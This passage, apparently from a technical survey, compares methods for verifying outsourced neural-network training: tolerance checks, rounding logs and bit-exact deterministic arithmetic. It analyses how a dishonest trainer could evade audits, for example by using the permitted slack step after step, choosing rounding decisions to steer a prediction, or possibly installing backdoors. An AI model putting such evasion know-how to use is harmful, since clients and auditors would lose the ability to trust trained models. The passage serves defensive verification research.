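| Proof-of-Learning | Qwen3-4B | 0% | 5% | 13% | 31% | 100% |
| Proof-of-Learning | ResNet-152 | 60% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| OVIG | All three | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Long intervals let the trainer store fewer states, so OVIG's last row is probably its most useful result. The comparison is not entirely fair to the other methods, because Su and colleagues rebuilt only each method's decision rule and used it to limit $\lambda$. They also tested RTTD on a language model after ten steps, although it was designed for classifiers and much longer stretches of training.

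### Attacks that nobody has tried

The adaptive attack targeted individual predictions that were already close to flipping. These were the easiest targets available, which makes the 0% result more impressive in one way. But a backdoor has to make the model respond to a trigger across many different inputs, and no experiment tested whether a trainer can install one within the boundary. Installing one would probably take a larger change in the weights than flipping a single prediction, though it could have less effect on the ordinary data that the check uses.

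Su and colleagues also exclude attacks on the optimizer's internal values. The endpoint gradients depend only on the weights, so they can't be used to check Adam's running averages. The next replay starts from those averages, so if they are wrong, an honest replay will reproduce the wrong updates and match the trainer's result. OVIG includes a consistency test for these values, but Su and colleagues give no tolerance for it and don't evaluate it. Their cost estimates and transfer tests use plain gradient descent, which has no such averages, whereas most language models are trained with Adam or a close variant.

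Another limitation is that in most of the tests on Qwen3-4B, the committee checked only one matrix, with less than 1% of the model's weights. Differences between honest runs also stayed within the raw boundary when about a billion weights were trainable, but Su and colleagues didn't report attacks at that size. In the test of undeclared FP16, the declared precision was FP32. Runs that use 16-bit numbers throughout would probably need a looser boundary, because their honest rounding differences are larger.

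The evidence so far supports using OVIG to detect shortcuts and crude tampering, but there is much less evidence that it would catch a patient attacker trying to install a backdoor.

### What tolerance saves

Despite these gaps, tolerance lets the trainer keep its fastest kernels, which is hard to do with exact methods. The trainer avoids the slowdown that a fixed order of additions causes in the backward pass of attention, and doesn't have to produce a rounding log or replace its matrix library.

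Accepting small differences also gives the client a wider choice of auditors. In Su and colleagues' hardware test, the trainer used one GPU model and the verifiers used three others, and a boundary calibrated on any of the three worked for all of them. Tolerance also helps trainers with slightly faulty hardware. A single flipped bit that barely changes the weights would probably pass, but it would fail a hash comparison just as fraud would.

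An auditor who accepts small differences can't just compare hashes, because measuring how far apart two tensors are requires the tensors themselves. OVIG's committee members have to download complete training states, and TAO's challenger needs the provider's intermediate results, whereas Verde's referee works mostly with hashes.

TAO's tests also suggest that the description "unmodified kernels" has limits. They ran in FP32 with deterministic library settings and without TF32, a faster but less precise number format. The deterministic settings added only 0.3% to Qwen3-8B's running time, but that figure compares two FP32 setups, so it doesn't include the speed a provider loses by not using 16-bit arithmetic.

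### When permitted errors add up

A tolerance check treats each interval separately. The committee starts from the trainer's committed state, including any deviation that an earlier check accepted, and allows further deviation in the next interval. A trainer who deviates by the maximum allowed amount every time could therefore end up far from any honest run without failing a check.

Let $D_i$ be the accumulated deviation after interval $i$, $b$ the deviation that the check permits per interval, and $a$ the factor by which training amplifies an existing deviation during one interval. In the worst case,

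$$D_{i+1} = a\,D_i + b, \qquad D_K = b\,\frac{a^K - 1}{a - 1} \quad (a \ne 1)$$

if $D_0 = 0$. If $a$ is below 1, training gradually erases old deviations, and the total never exceeds $b/(1-a)$. If $a$ equals 1, the total is $Kb$. If $a$ is above 1, the total grows exponentially.

In 100 steps of the experiment on Qwen3-4B, the permitted tampering achieved 1/71,000 of what the median target required. The following figures are rough extrapolations from that result and assume a check after every step.

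| Amplification per step | Steps until the median prediction changes |
|---|---|
| None | 7.1 million |
| 0.1% | About 8,900 |
| 1% | About 1,200 |

The slack hardly matters without amplification, since few fine-tuning jobs last for millions of steps, but even slight amplification could make it matter in a run of ordinary length. The last two rows are pessimistic because they assume that training amplifies the deviation in exactly the direction the attacker wants. Much of the growth may be in other directions, and the honest part of each update keeps moving the model towards the right answers. However, rounding differences in Xin's small mixture-of-experts models grew far faster than 1% per step for a while. Such differences probably grow much more slowly when fine-tuning one matrix with a low learning rate.

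Su and colleagues ran the adaptive attack for only 100 steps, so their results don't settle the question. It would be simple to design a longer experiment that lets the attacker use the full allowance for 10,000 steps or more and measures how the effect on the target grows.

An auditor who replays a longer stretch, starting from an earlier checkpoint, will see more of the accumulated deviation. But rounding differences between honest runs also grow over that stretch, so the threshold has to grow with them. The threshold can be zero only if the auditor can reproduce the trainer's rounding exactly.

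## Recording the trainer's rounding decisions

Srivastava and colleagues remove the differences between GPUs' results instead of tolerating them. The trainer computes with more digits than the model needs, rounds often, and records which way it rounded in a rounding log. An auditor with a different type of GPU copies these decisions and should end up with exactly the same weights, so the two can go back to comparing hashes.

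### Why rounding alone is not enough

If the client wants a model in FP32, the trainer and auditor both compute each layer in FP64, which has 52 mantissa bits instead of 23, and round the layer's output to the nearest FP32 number. They do the same with the gradients passed between layers in the backward pass. FP32 numbers are about 537 million times further apart than FP64 numbers, so rounding usually removes a difference in the last few FP64 digits.

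A difference between the two machines' results remains after rounding if the results fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. In this decimal example, both machines compute seven decimal places and round to two.

| Trainer computes | Auditor computes | Trainer rounds to | Auditor rounds to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3412345 | 2.3412348 | 2.34 | 2.34 |
| 2.3450001 | 2.3449998 | 2.35 | 2.34 |

The machines differ by 0.0000003 in both rows. In the second row, the boundary, 2.345, lies between the two results, so rounding turns the difference into 0.01. Such cases are rare, but one training step can produce hundreds of millions of values. When Srivastava and colleagues tried FP64 with rounding but no log, the models still diverged.

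### What the trainer writes down

The trainer logs one of three entries for every value $x$ that it rounds to $R(x)$: 0 for "down", 1 for "ignore" or 2 for "up". The auditor computes its own value and then reads the entry. If the auditor would round down but the entry is "up", it rounds up instead, and vice versa. Otherwise it keeps its own result. In the second row above, the trainer logs "up" and the auditor changes 2.34 to 2.35.

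The "ignore" entry prevents false corrections. Suppose the trainer computes 2.3399999 and the auditor 2.3400002. Both values round to 2.34, but the trainer rounds up and the auditor rounds down. If the trainer logged "up", the auditor would round up to 2.35 and create a mismatch. The trainer therefore logs "ignore" whenever $x$ lies within a threshold $\tau$ of $R(x)$.

Let $s$ be the gap between neighbouring rounded numbers and $d$ the largest possible difference between the trainer's value and the auditor's. To prevent false corrections, $\tau$ must be at least $d$. The trainer must also log every value within $d$ of a boundary, and boundaries lie $s/2$ from the rounded numbers. Together,

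$$d \le \tau \le \frac{s}{2} - d$$

A suitable $\tau$ exists only if $d \le s/4$. Srivastava and colleagues assume that this holds for every layer, which means that two GPUs' results never differ by more than a quarter of an FP32 gap.

Within these limits a higher threshold is better, because long runs of "ignore" compress well. To find the highest safe value for each type of layer, the researchers ran the layer on pairs of GPUs and looked at the outputs that the two GPUs rounded differently. In convolutions, which slide a small filter over an image, these outputs lay up to 0.195 of a gap from the boundary. The maximum was 0.035 in ordinary linear layers and 0.001 in layers that only rescale their inputs.

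Five three-valued entries have $3^5 = 243$ possible combinations, so they fit into one byte, which can represent 256 values. This takes 1.6 bits per entry, close to the theoretical minimum of 1.58.

### The auditor and the judge

The trainer hashes the weights every $k$ steps, builds a Merkle tree over the hashes and keeps the log. If the client becomes suspicious, it asks an auditor to challenge the trainer, who must hand over the log, the random seeds, the rounding precision and the value of $k$. The auditor repeats the whole run, uses the log to correct its rounding and builds its own tree. If the two roots match, the trainer passes.

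If the trainer's and auditor's Merkle roots differ, a binary search down the two trees finds the disputed stretch of training between two neighbouring checkpoints. The auditor can take the Merkle proofs for these checkpoints to the judge, or referee, who re-runs the stretch and penalises either the trainer for training incorrectly or the auditor for raising a false alarm. The judge also needs the trainer's rounding log, since its GPU may be a different type from both of theirs. A trainer who refuses to reveal part of its tree in time fails the audit.

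The published algorithm hashes only the weights. If the run uses Adam, the judge also needs Adam's running averages as they stood at the start of the disputed stretch, and the trainer has not committed to those. Hashing the complete training state would fix this.

Srivastava and colleagues suggest that two competing training companies could audit each other. But a company fine-tuning its own secret model would have to show its auditor the weights, and may not trust a competitor with them.

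### What the experiments found

Srivastava and colleagues trained ResNet-50, an image classifier, from scratch on 50,000 small pictures and fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model, on 1.1 million tokens (word fragments) of Shakespeare. They tested every pairing of three NVIDIA GPUs: the A40, the Titan XP and the RTX 2080 Ti. With the log, the trainer and auditor had identical weights throughout training in every pairing.

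| Per training step | ResNet-50 (23 million weights) | GPT-2 (117 million weights) |
|---|---|---|
| Time without rounding or logging | 24 s | 8 s |
| Trainer's time | 28 s (1.2 times) | 11 s (1.4 times) |
| Auditor's time | 31 s (1.3 times) | 13.5 s (1.7 times) |
| Log with one byte per entry | 456 MB | 92 MB |
| Log with five entries per byte | 105 MB | 22 MB |
| Smallest log after further compression | 91 MB | 18 MB |
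| Corrections by the auditor | about 25 | about 21 |

The reported slowdown of 1.2 to 1.4 times probably understates the overhead compared with ordinary FP32 training. Srivastava and colleagues describe the baseline only as training without rounding or writing to disk, and don't give its precision. All three GPUs compute many times more slowly in FP64 than in FP32, so an FP32 baseline would likely have shown a much larger slowdown. The baseline probably used FP64 already, in which case the figures show only the time added by rounding and logging.

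Saving GPT-2's training state at every step, as the strictest form of Proof-of-Learning requires, would take 2.78 GB per step, about 140 times as much as the log. The log's size advantage is smaller for ResNet-50, where one step's entries are about as large as a copy of the weights. A full 100-epoch run has about 78,200 steps, so its log would fill 7 to 8 terabytes.

The auditor uses almost none of this data. For ResNet-50, it needed about one entry in 18 million, or 25 in total. A list of just those positions would take less than 100 bytes, but the trainer doesn't know which values will come out differently on someone else's GPU. Srivastava and colleagues think predicting these cases better is the most promising way to shrink the log.

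Coarser rounding also reduces the number of corrections the auditor makes. With five fewer mantissa bits than FP32, the auditor made none in either task. Keeping six fewer bits didn't change the models' accuracy, but it slowed training. The log could still be needed with coarse rounding, because a mismatch too rare to appear in the measured steps could occur several times in 78,200 steps, and one uncorrected value can change every later hash.

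### How much freedom the log gives a dishonest trainer

The auditor follows the log, so the trainer has some influence over the result. If the trainer knows the auditor's GPU model and finds $n$ values that the two machines would round differently, it can choose among up to $2^n$ models, because the auditor will accept either rounding direction for each value. A single ResNet-50 step has 25 such borderline values, which allow 33.5 million combinations, and a full run has about two million such values.

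Srivastava and colleagues think this is mostly harmless. These models all come from the agreed data and settings, so the trainer can only pick from what correct training might have produced and can't install a backdoor of its own design. The models should also be similar. In their tests, the outputs of models trained on different GPUs were 0.26 apart on average, compared with 5.3 for models that had seen the data in a different order. They argue that a client who would accept any random order is unlikely to object to any model the trainer could select.

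This argument relies on a selected model being like a random one. A client can accept any random data order because nobody chose it for its effect. A trainer who wants the model to approve one particular loan applicant could keep trying different rounding decisions until it does. If one in a thousand of the permitted models approves the applicant, the trainer needs about a thousand attempts. If each attempt repeats only the last 1% of the run, together they take as much compute as ten full runs. Changes that late usually have little effect, which may protect the client somewhat. But the measured distances come from small models, and rounding differences left the language models that Chang and colleagues trained almost as far apart as different seeds did.

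The auditor's correction rule has a more basic problem. The security argument depends on the auditor copying a decision only when its own value is close to a boundary, but the published algorithm doesn't check this. If the auditor computes 2.3412 and the logged decision is "up", the algorithm returns 2.35, although no honest trainer's value could have been near 2.345. A dishonest trainer could therefore choose the rounding direction for every logged value, not just the 25 borderline ones.

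The auditor can easily add the missing check and treat an impossible entry as evidence of fraud, but the trainer would still have considerable freedom. In linear layers, the auditor would have to accept rounding in either direction for about 7% of all values, those within 0.035 of a gap on either side of a boundary. A separate error bound for each value would narrow this band but take more computation. Each wrong decision shifts a value by no more than about one part in eight million. Srivastava and colleagues leave open what a trainer could achieve by combining many such shifts.

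### Objections from the designers of Verde

Arun and colleagues, whose own library RepOps needs no log, object that nothing guarantees the limit on $d$. They are right, because the limit can fail when the terms of a sum nearly cancel. In FP64, computing 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.3 from left to right gives $2^{-54}$, while starting with 0.2 − 0.3 gives $2^{-55}$. FP32 can store both numbers exactly, so rounding changes neither, and one remains twice as large as the other. The trainer logs "ignore" because its value is already an FP32 number, so the auditor gets no correction to apply.

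This can happen when an output is very close to zero. The worst-case formula for rounding errors guarantees a small enough difference in a sum of 4,096 terms only if the terms' absolute values add up to less than roughly 16,000 times the result, which may not hold for such an output. These outputs often do no harm because the next layer adds them to much larger numbers and rounds again, which may be why the experiments still produced identical weights. If the limit does fail, an honest trainer would probably be the one harmed, because their hashes would no longer match.

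Another objection is that the method needs higher precision than the model, while most large models now train mainly in 16-bit formats. A trainer could avoid FP64 by rounding FP32 results to BF16. But BF16 numbers are only 65,536 times further apart than FP32 numbers, whereas FP32 numbers are about 537 million times further apart than FP64 numbers, so the trainer's and auditor's results would fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary far more often. If corrections increase in proportion, the GPT-2 auditor would make about 170,000 per step instead of 21, and a dishonest trainer would have more decisions to manipulate.

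Arun and colleagues also criticise the size of the logs, but they understate the problem because they describe 18 MB per step as the log of a model with 1.5 billion weights. The GPT-2 version in the experiment had only 117 million.

The size of the log depends less on the number of weights than on the amount of data, because the trainer logs every layer's outputs for every token. GPT-2 produced about 35 kilobytes of log per token. Donaghy and colleagues' speed tests for OPEN-1B used 4.72 million tokens per step. At GPT-2's rate, each step would produce 166 gigabytes of log, and the full run of 80,957 steps would produce about 13 petabytes. The true figure would be higher, because a larger model has more outputs per token.

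Fine-tuning only a few layers doesn't avoid the problem, because the auditor still has to reproduce the whole model's computation. Su and colleagues therefore estimate that the rounding log needs about 1,149 times as much storage and data transfer as OVIG.

### Later work without the log

Srivastava and Boneh, two of the method's three inventors, have since developed an alternative, Hawkeye, with Badash and colleagues. Hawkeye lets the trainer use its normal GPU code and store no rounding decisions. The auditor instead runs a CPU program that imitates the tensor cores of the trainer's GPU.

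To write that program, the researchers had to find out how the circuits add. They used much the same test with cancelling numbers as Yang and colleagues did on cuBLAS. For 16-bit inputs, the A100's generation adds the running total and the first eight of sixteen products, then adds the other eight. The H100's generation adds all sixteen to the running total at once and keeps one more bit. Both cut off surplus digits instead of rounding to the nearest number.

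The imitation matched the real circuits in all 100,000 random multiplications of 16 × 16 matrices, but it is slow. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices took 41 to 53 seconds on an Apple M4 Pro processor. At that speed, the matrix multiplications in one of the GPT-2 steps above would take about two minutes, whereas the auditor with the rounding log needed 13.5 seconds for the whole step. Badash and colleagues leave complete models and distributed training to future work.

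*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) applies the same idea to finished models and imitates the GPU's software as well as its circuits. It concludes that an auditor can reproduce every bit if they know the hardware, software versions, weights, parallel layout and batch sizes. Only the batch sizes change during inference, so a provider could replace a log of rounding decisions with a short list of settings and a record of batch sizes. In training, the declared procedure already fixes the batch size. But imitation can't reproduce atomic additions, so the trainer would first have to remove them from the backward pass of attention.

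Srivastava et al. also left distributed training to future work. Donaghy et al. and Rhyner et al. have since reproduced runs on many GPUs bit for bit, but they made the arithmetic itself reproducible, so they had no rounding differences to log.

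## Making the arithmetic identical on every machine

Tolerance checks accept rounding differences, and rounding logs let an auditor copy them. Engineers can also prevent the differences by fixing the order of every addition, imitating one machine's arithmetic on another, or using numbers that a computer can add without rounding.

### Fixing the order of additions

RepOps, the library behind Verde, fixes the order. Each entry of a matrix product $C = AB$ is a sum:

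$$C_{ij} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} A_{ik} B_{kj}$$

A simple program computes the matrix product with three nested loops, over $i$, $j$ and $k$. The loops over $i$ and $j$ pick which entry to compute. No entry depends on another, so a GPU can compute thousands at once, in any order. Only the loop over $k$ adds numbers, and RepOps always runs it sequentially, from the first product to the last, so each entry has the same reduction order on every GPU.

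This leaves plenty of parallel work if the matrices are large. The product of two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices has 16.8 million entries, but that of two 256 × 256 matrices has only 65,536, which may leave part of a GPU idle. In benchmarks by Arun and colleagues, RepOps took about 200% longer than ordinary software for 256 × 256 matrices. For large matrices, the overhead settled at 60–70% on an RTX 3090 and about 35% on a T4.

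A fixed order of operations gives identical results on different chips only if the chips also round the same way. RepOps therefore supported only FP32 in 2025, because that is the format in which NVIDIA's GPUs most widely follow the IEEE 754 standard. It also included its own versions of functions such as exp and tanh.

The table shows how much longer whole models took with RepOps than with ordinary FP32 software.

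| Model | GPU | Inference | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (66 million weights) | T4 | 74% | 258% |
| DistilBERT | A100 (40 GB) | 84% | 312% |
| Llama (one billion weights) | T4 | 218% | 374% |
| Llama (one billion weights) | A100 (40 GB) | 58% | 67% |
| Llama (eight billion weights) | A100 (80 GB) | 98% | 126% |

The last training figure is for LoRA fine-tuning, which trains small additional matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. DistilBERT did badly partly because its matrices are small and partly because the developers had not optimised some of its operators.

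Even in the best training result, two trainers using RepOps do as much work as 3.3 ordinary runs, while a majority vote among three trainers with identical GPUs would take only three. In return for the extra work, the client can hire trainers with different GPUs and needs only one of them to be honest. The 67% overhead per trainer is measured against FP32. An A100's peak speed is 16 times higher in BF16, so the overhead is far larger for a client who would otherwise have trained in BF16.

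Arun and colleagues adopted the idea from RepDL, an open-source library from Microsoft. According to Yang and colleagues, RepDL fixes the order of additions and also enforces correct rounding, so a function such as exp always returns the representable number closest to the exact value. Two programs that round correctly get the same result for such a function even if they compute it with different formulas. RepDL is meant to make training and inference identical across machines, but Rhyner and colleagues say it only partly supports different hardware and the backward pass, and they list no figure for its overhead.

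### What Gensyn's current software covers

RepOps has grown considerably since then, mostly for inference. *Introducing REE* (Ortega, Decker and Bonneville) presented Gensyn's Reproducible Execution Environment as a way to run a trained model so that someone else can repeat the run on different hardware. Gensyn's documentation for version 0.8.0 lists models with up to 72 billion weights. The software runs on NVIDIA GPUs, Apple chips and CPUs, and has reproducible operators for 8-bit attention and mixture-of-experts layers.

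The largest models need several GPUs. The software splits them using pipeline parallelism, which puts whole layers on different GPUs, and it gives the same output whether a model is kept whole or split into eight parts. Pipeline parallelism is the easiest kind of splitting to make reproducible because no sum has to be divided between GPUs.

According to the documentation, the RepOps operators include everything needed to train a neural network. But the released environment only runs inference, and the documentation doesn't describe a way to train a model with it, so a client can't yet use it to order a reproducible training run.

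New versions can also change the output bits. Version 0.6.0 changed the output of a normalisation operator, and version 0.8.0 changed how NVIDIA GPUs compute attention over more than 256 tokens. Some honest results from older versions therefore don't match when someone repeats the computation with a newer one. The declared procedure has to name the exact version, and an auditor has to be able to obtain that version years later. This could be a problem because parts of the environment are proprietary and users download them from Gensyn's servers.

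### Repeatable results on one type of GPU

Many developers only need a model to give the same result every time on the hardware they already have, even if the batch size changes. Thinking Machines Lab published batch-invariant kernels for this purpose in 2025. *Detent* (2026) explains that the kernels use a single configuration for matrix multiplication and a fixed split size for attention.

Suppose attention combines information from 1,000 tokens. An ordinary kernel might split them into two parts of 500 if the GPU is busy and four parts of 250 if it isn't, which changes the reduction order. With a fixed split size of 256, the parts contain 256, 256, 256 and 232 tokens however many requests the GPU is handling.

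*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* reports that 1,000 repeated runs of Qwen3-8B, a language model with eight billion weights, gave identical outputs with these kernels but were about 61.5% slower. The developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, later reduced the slowdown to about 34%. The kernels don't cover the backward pass and aren't guaranteed to give identical outputs on other types of GPU, but an auditor could still use them to regenerate the rollouts of a reinforcement-learning run.

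An auditor who can copy the trainer's batch sizes may not need special kernels to keep batching from affecting the results, because *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* found that the contents of the other requests in a batch never changed a result.

The model DeepSeek-V4 shows that full training can be deterministic on a very large scale. Its developers wanted identical bits in pretraining, later training and inference, and *DeepSeek-V4* describes how they rewrote much of their software to get them:

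- They replaced cuBLAS with their own matrix library and mostly stopped using split-K. One multiplication with only 24 output columns still needs it for small batches. There, each part of the sum goes to a separate place in memory, and a second kernel adds the parts in a fixed order.
- For attention during text generation, they wrote two kernels. One computes a whole sequence on a single processing unit of the GPU, and the other spreads the sequence over several units that would otherwise be idle. Both add in the same order.
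- In the backward pass of attention, each processing unit now has its own buffer instead of atomically adding to a shared total. The GPU then adds up the buffers in a fixed order.
- In mixture-of-experts layers, several GPUs used to compete for positions in the same buffer. The new software works out the order of the tokens beforehand and gives each sending GPU its own region.

The report calls the performance overhead minimal but gives no figure for a complete training step. DeepSeek's engineers also had to write and maintain these kernels, which a small training company probably couldn't afford. DeepSeek doesn't claim that the kernels produce identical bits on different types of GPU, so an outside auditor would need DeepSeek's software and the same type of GPU.

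### Rebuilding a closed library

Most trainers will want to keep using cuBLAS. Yang and colleagues worked out its reduction orders from outside and built an open replacement. For each GPU type and cuBLAS version, they made a table that briefly describes how cuBLAS multiplies matrices of each shape. Each description records where cuBLAS splits the sum, how many products one tensor-core instruction adds, which format holds the partial sums and how cuBLAS combines them. It omits settings that affect only speed, such as the size of the output tiles.

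The replacement reproduced cuBLAS's results bit for bit on the H100, GB200 and GB300 for every shape except those where cuBLAS leaves out the last terms of the sum.

For matrix products of more than five billion operations, the fixed-order replacement ran at 56–93% of the speed of cuBLAS. Kernels from PyTorch's compiler, which weren't restricted to a fixed order, reached only 61–88%, so most of the slowdown probably has other causes.

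The replacement matches cuBLAS when both run on the same type of GPU. Yang and colleagues didn't test whether one description produces the same bits on two GPU types, and it probably won't always, because tensor cores differ in internal precision. The replacement does protect an auditor from software updates, because the auditor can still run the old method if a newer cuBLAS uses another one for the disputed shape.

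Yang and colleagues also changed the compiler of Triton, a programming language for GPU kernels, so that compiled kernels always add up a row of numbers with the same balanced tree, regardless of how many threads do the work. The kernel adds neighbouring numbers first, then neighbouring sums, and so on. The researchers tested 27 combinations of kernel and GPU, using H100s and GB300s, and in 19 of them the fixed-order version came within 10% of the speed of the free-order mode.

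On the H100, six of ten kernels were at least as fast as their free-order versions, because once the tree is fixed, the compiler can move numbers between threads without changing the result, and some of these arrangements are faster. On the GB300, the slowest kernel reached only 57% of the free-order speed.

Autotuning can also be kept. Yang and colleagues wrote a checker that reads compiled kernels and groups those certain to produce the same bits, so the autotuner can look for the fastest kernel within one group. Across 51,152 configurations on a GB300, the checker never grouped two kernels with different results.

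### Imitating the trainer's GPU

Hawkeye imitates NVIDIA's tensor cores on a CPU. To write it, Badash and colleagues designed five tests to find out exactly what a tensor core does when it multiplies two 16 × 16 matrices. The results below are for FP16 on Ampere GPUs, the A100's generation.

1. **Order.** They gave a group of products large values that cancel and all other products tiny values, then repeated the calculation with the whole group set to zero. If both results are the same, the GPU adds up the group before anything else joins it. This is how they found Ampere's two-stage order.
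2. **Internal precision.** They computed $1 - 1 + 2^{-c}$ for larger and larger $c$. The small term survived up to $c = 24$ and vanished at 25.
3. **Rounding.** For $1 - 1 + 2^{-24} + 2^{-25}$, with the last two terms supplied as one product, the GPU returned $2^{-24}$, which showed that it cuts off surplus digits.
4. **Normalisation.** In standard floating-point form, 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 becomes 1.125 × 2¹. If the GPU converted products to this form before adding them, a term of $2^{-24}$ would be lost in $2.25 - 2.25 + 2^{-24}$. It survived, so the conversion comes after the addition.
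5. **Very small inputs.** Numbers near the bottom of a format's range, called subnormal numbers, have fewer significant digits. The GPU doesn't restore the missing precision when it multiplies them.

BF16 needed further tests because its range is much wider. Within one group, for example, the running total could exceed the largest FP32 number and still give the right answer if later terms brought it back down. An emulator that used ordinary FP32 additions would return infinity in that case.

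The L40S's generation, Ada Lovelace, has the same structure as Ampere, while the H100's generation, Hopper, has the single-stage design already described. Badash and colleagues report perfectly reproducing 4,096 × 4,096 products on all three, but the bit-by-bit tests they describe in detail used 16 × 16 matrices and specially written kernels.

That difference matters because a sum of 4,096 products takes 256 such instructions, and the kernel decides how to combine their results. Badash and colleagues say that an auditor only needs to know which GPU the trainer used, which is enough if the kernel's summation order is known. Because cuBLAS may split the sum, the auditor also needs its reduction order, which Yang and colleagues tabulate for the H100. Together, the two methods could probably reproduce a complete cuBLAS product on a CPU.

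### Why a slow emulator is good enough for a referee

At its peak speed, an A100 multiplies two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices in FP16 in less than half a millisecond. Hawkeye takes 51 seconds, over 100,000 times as long. That is too slow to replay a whole training run, but the referee in refereed delegation only has to recompute one operator.

In a model with eight billion weights that processes 8,192 tokens per step, one of the larger operators might multiply an 8,192 × 4,096 matrix by a 4,096 × 14,336 matrix. At the speed above, Hawkeye would need about six minutes for this operator and about 40 hours for all the matrix products in the step. The referee would also have to download the operator's inputs, which total less than 200 megabytes. If a trainer names the single output entry that it disputes, as in the matrix game of Teutsch and Reitwießner, the referee only has to add up 4,096 products,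 which takes a few microseconds.

Hawkeye lets the referee check the trainers' work without owning their type of GPU, but it doesn't make different GPU types produce identical results. If one trainer uses A100s and the other H100s, one of them would have to emulate the other's GPU for the entire run to match its results. The trainers therefore still need the same GPU type and deterministic kernels.

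The other limitation is that Badash and colleagues leave attention and convolutions to future work, although they point to an existing library that reproduces NVIDIA's element-wise functions on a CPU. To resolve a dispute over an attention operator, a referee would have to split it into matrix products and simpler functions, and know the order in which the original kernel combined them.

### Numbers that add without rounding

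The order of additions does not affect the result if every addition is exact. Integer addition is exact, and fixed-point numbers extend this property to fractions. A fixed-point number is an integer with an agreed position for the binary point. In the Q16.16 format, a 32-bit integer $n$ stands for $n/65536$, which leaves 16 bits for the fraction.

In FP64, 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.3 gave two different answers, depending on the order. In Q16.16, the three numbers become the integers 6,554, 13,107 and 19,661:

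$$(6554 + 13107) - 19661 = 0, \qquad 6554 + (13107 - 19661) = 0$$

Converting the inputs rounds each one once, in the same way on every machine. After that, any chip gets the same total regardless of the order in which it adds the converted values.

This can fail if the total overflows. Q16.16 can represent numbers from −32,768 to just under 32,768. Suppose a program adds 30,000, 10,000 and −20,000. If the hardware caps the total at the largest value it can represent, the result is about 12,768 in this order, but 20,000 if the −20,000 comes second. If the total wraps around to negative numbers, the result is 20,000 in either order. In *Byzantine Accountability Without Consensus*, Gillespie (2026) therefore requires any system that uses fixed-width integers to specify what happens on overflow.

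Gillespie uses Q16.16 fixed-point arithmetic to combine contributions from many computers, some of them malicious. The program discards suspicious contributions and averages the rest. A difference in the last digit can change which contributions it discards, and the average then jumps by an amount that doesn't shrink with the rounding difference. No tolerance is therefore safe, and the router in a mixture-of-experts model causes so much trouble for the same reason. In a prototype with ten computers, all the honest ones computed byte-identical results.

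Training needs a much wider range of numbers than Q16.16 offers. The smallest step in this format is about 0.000015. Adam keeps a running average of squared gradients, and the square of a gradient of 0.001 is 0.000001, which rounds to zero. Adam divides by the square root of that average, so an average of zero makes the update meaningless. Moving the binary point to leave 28 bits for the fraction would preserve the small number, but it would limit all values to less than 8.

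More bits would solve both problems but make the arithmetic slower. Yang and colleagues note that a fixed-point total wide enough for every FP64 number takes 2,098 bits. Rhyner and colleagues list one library of this kind whose matrix multiplication was up to 16 times slower than an ordinary one.

A solution that needs less computation is to store numbers as small integers with a scale factor. The product of two 8-bit integers is at most 16,384, so a 32-bit total can hold more than 131,000 products without overflowing. That is enough for the sums in most layers, and current GPUs have fast circuits for multiplying 8-bit integers.

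*Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) applies integer arithmetic to complete models, including a large mixture-of-experts model, and reports identical outputs on different hardware. It covers only inference, which is easier because the weights don't change. In training, the scale factors have to change as the gradients grow and shrink, and every machine has to use the same ones.

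### Exact sums in four-bit training

CertiSum, a method by Rhyner and colleagues, gets exact sums from ordinary floating-point hardware. It works with MXFP4, a 4-bit format in which 32 numbers share one power-of-two scale. Relative to that scale, each number can only be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with either sign. These are all multiples of 0.5, so the product of any two is a multiple of 0.25.

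FP32 can represent every whole number up to $2^{24}$, or 16.8 million. Let $a_k$ and $b_k$ be the inputs, written as whole multiples of the smallest unit in their row. If

$$\sum_k |a_k b_k| < 2^{24}$$

then no partial sum can exceed the limit, whatever the order. Apart from some conditions on very large and very small scales, the GPU's normal FP32 addition is exact in that case.

If all the scales are equal, the largest possible product is 12 × 12 = 144, and a sum of 4,096 such products is 589,824, far below the limit. But if one block in each row has a scale 64 times larger than the others, a single product can reach 589,824, and the sum of 29 such products exceeds the limit.

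CertiSum collects a few statistics about each row while it converts the numbers to MXFP4, then uses those statistics to check whether a sum is certain to be exact. If so, it keeps the GPU's fast result. Otherwise, it recomputes the sum exactly. During 200 steps of training Qwen3-8B, 99.2% of the matrix entries stayed within the check's limit. For attention and most weight gradients, where the check would rarely succeed, CertiSum skips it and uses slower exact kernels from the start.

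With CertiSum, training steps took 11.8–60.5% longer than with ordinary MXFP4 on larger inputs, and up to 77.3% longer on smaller ones. In the best case, CertiSum was still 1.24 times as fast as ordinary BF16 training. A client who accepts a model trained in 4-bit numbers could therefore get reproducibility without training more slowly than in BF16. CertiSum doesn't help a client who needs BF16, because BF16 numbers have too many digits for most sums to stay exact.

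### Sums across many GPUs

When many GPUs contribute to the same sum, the order of addition must be fixed too. Suppose eight GPUs each hold one of the gradients $g_1$ to $g_8$. In DeepSeek-V4's training, the GPUs exchange pieces so that one GPU receives the first eighth of every gradient, the next GPU the second eighth, and so on. Each GPU then adds its eight pieces in FP32. Because this addition is local, the software can control its order.

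DeepSeek-V4 also rounds some gradients randomly up or down to BF16 before sending them, and a value is more likely to be rounded up the closer it is to the next BF16 number above it. An auditor has to reproduce those random choices as well.

This still ties the result to the number of GPUs. With four GPUs, each would add two gradients before communicating, which might not match the original order. A fixed tree avoids this:

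$$\big((g_1 + g_2) + (g_3 + g_4)\big) + \big((g_5 + g_6) + (g_7 + g_8)\big)$$

Four GPUs can compute one inner pair each, or two GPUs one half each, without changing any bit of the result. The brackets don't divide as evenly among three GPUs. TBIK, a set of kernels described in *Detent*, uses such a tree so that a matrix multiplication gives identical results when the number of GPUs sharing it changes. Rhyner and colleagues list its overhead as 22–63%.

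EasyScale, another system in their comparison, keeps results the same when the number of GPUs in data-parallel training changes. It adds less than 1% to the running time on one type of GPU. Across different types, the overhead rose to 236% for image models, so most of it came from making results match across GPU types.

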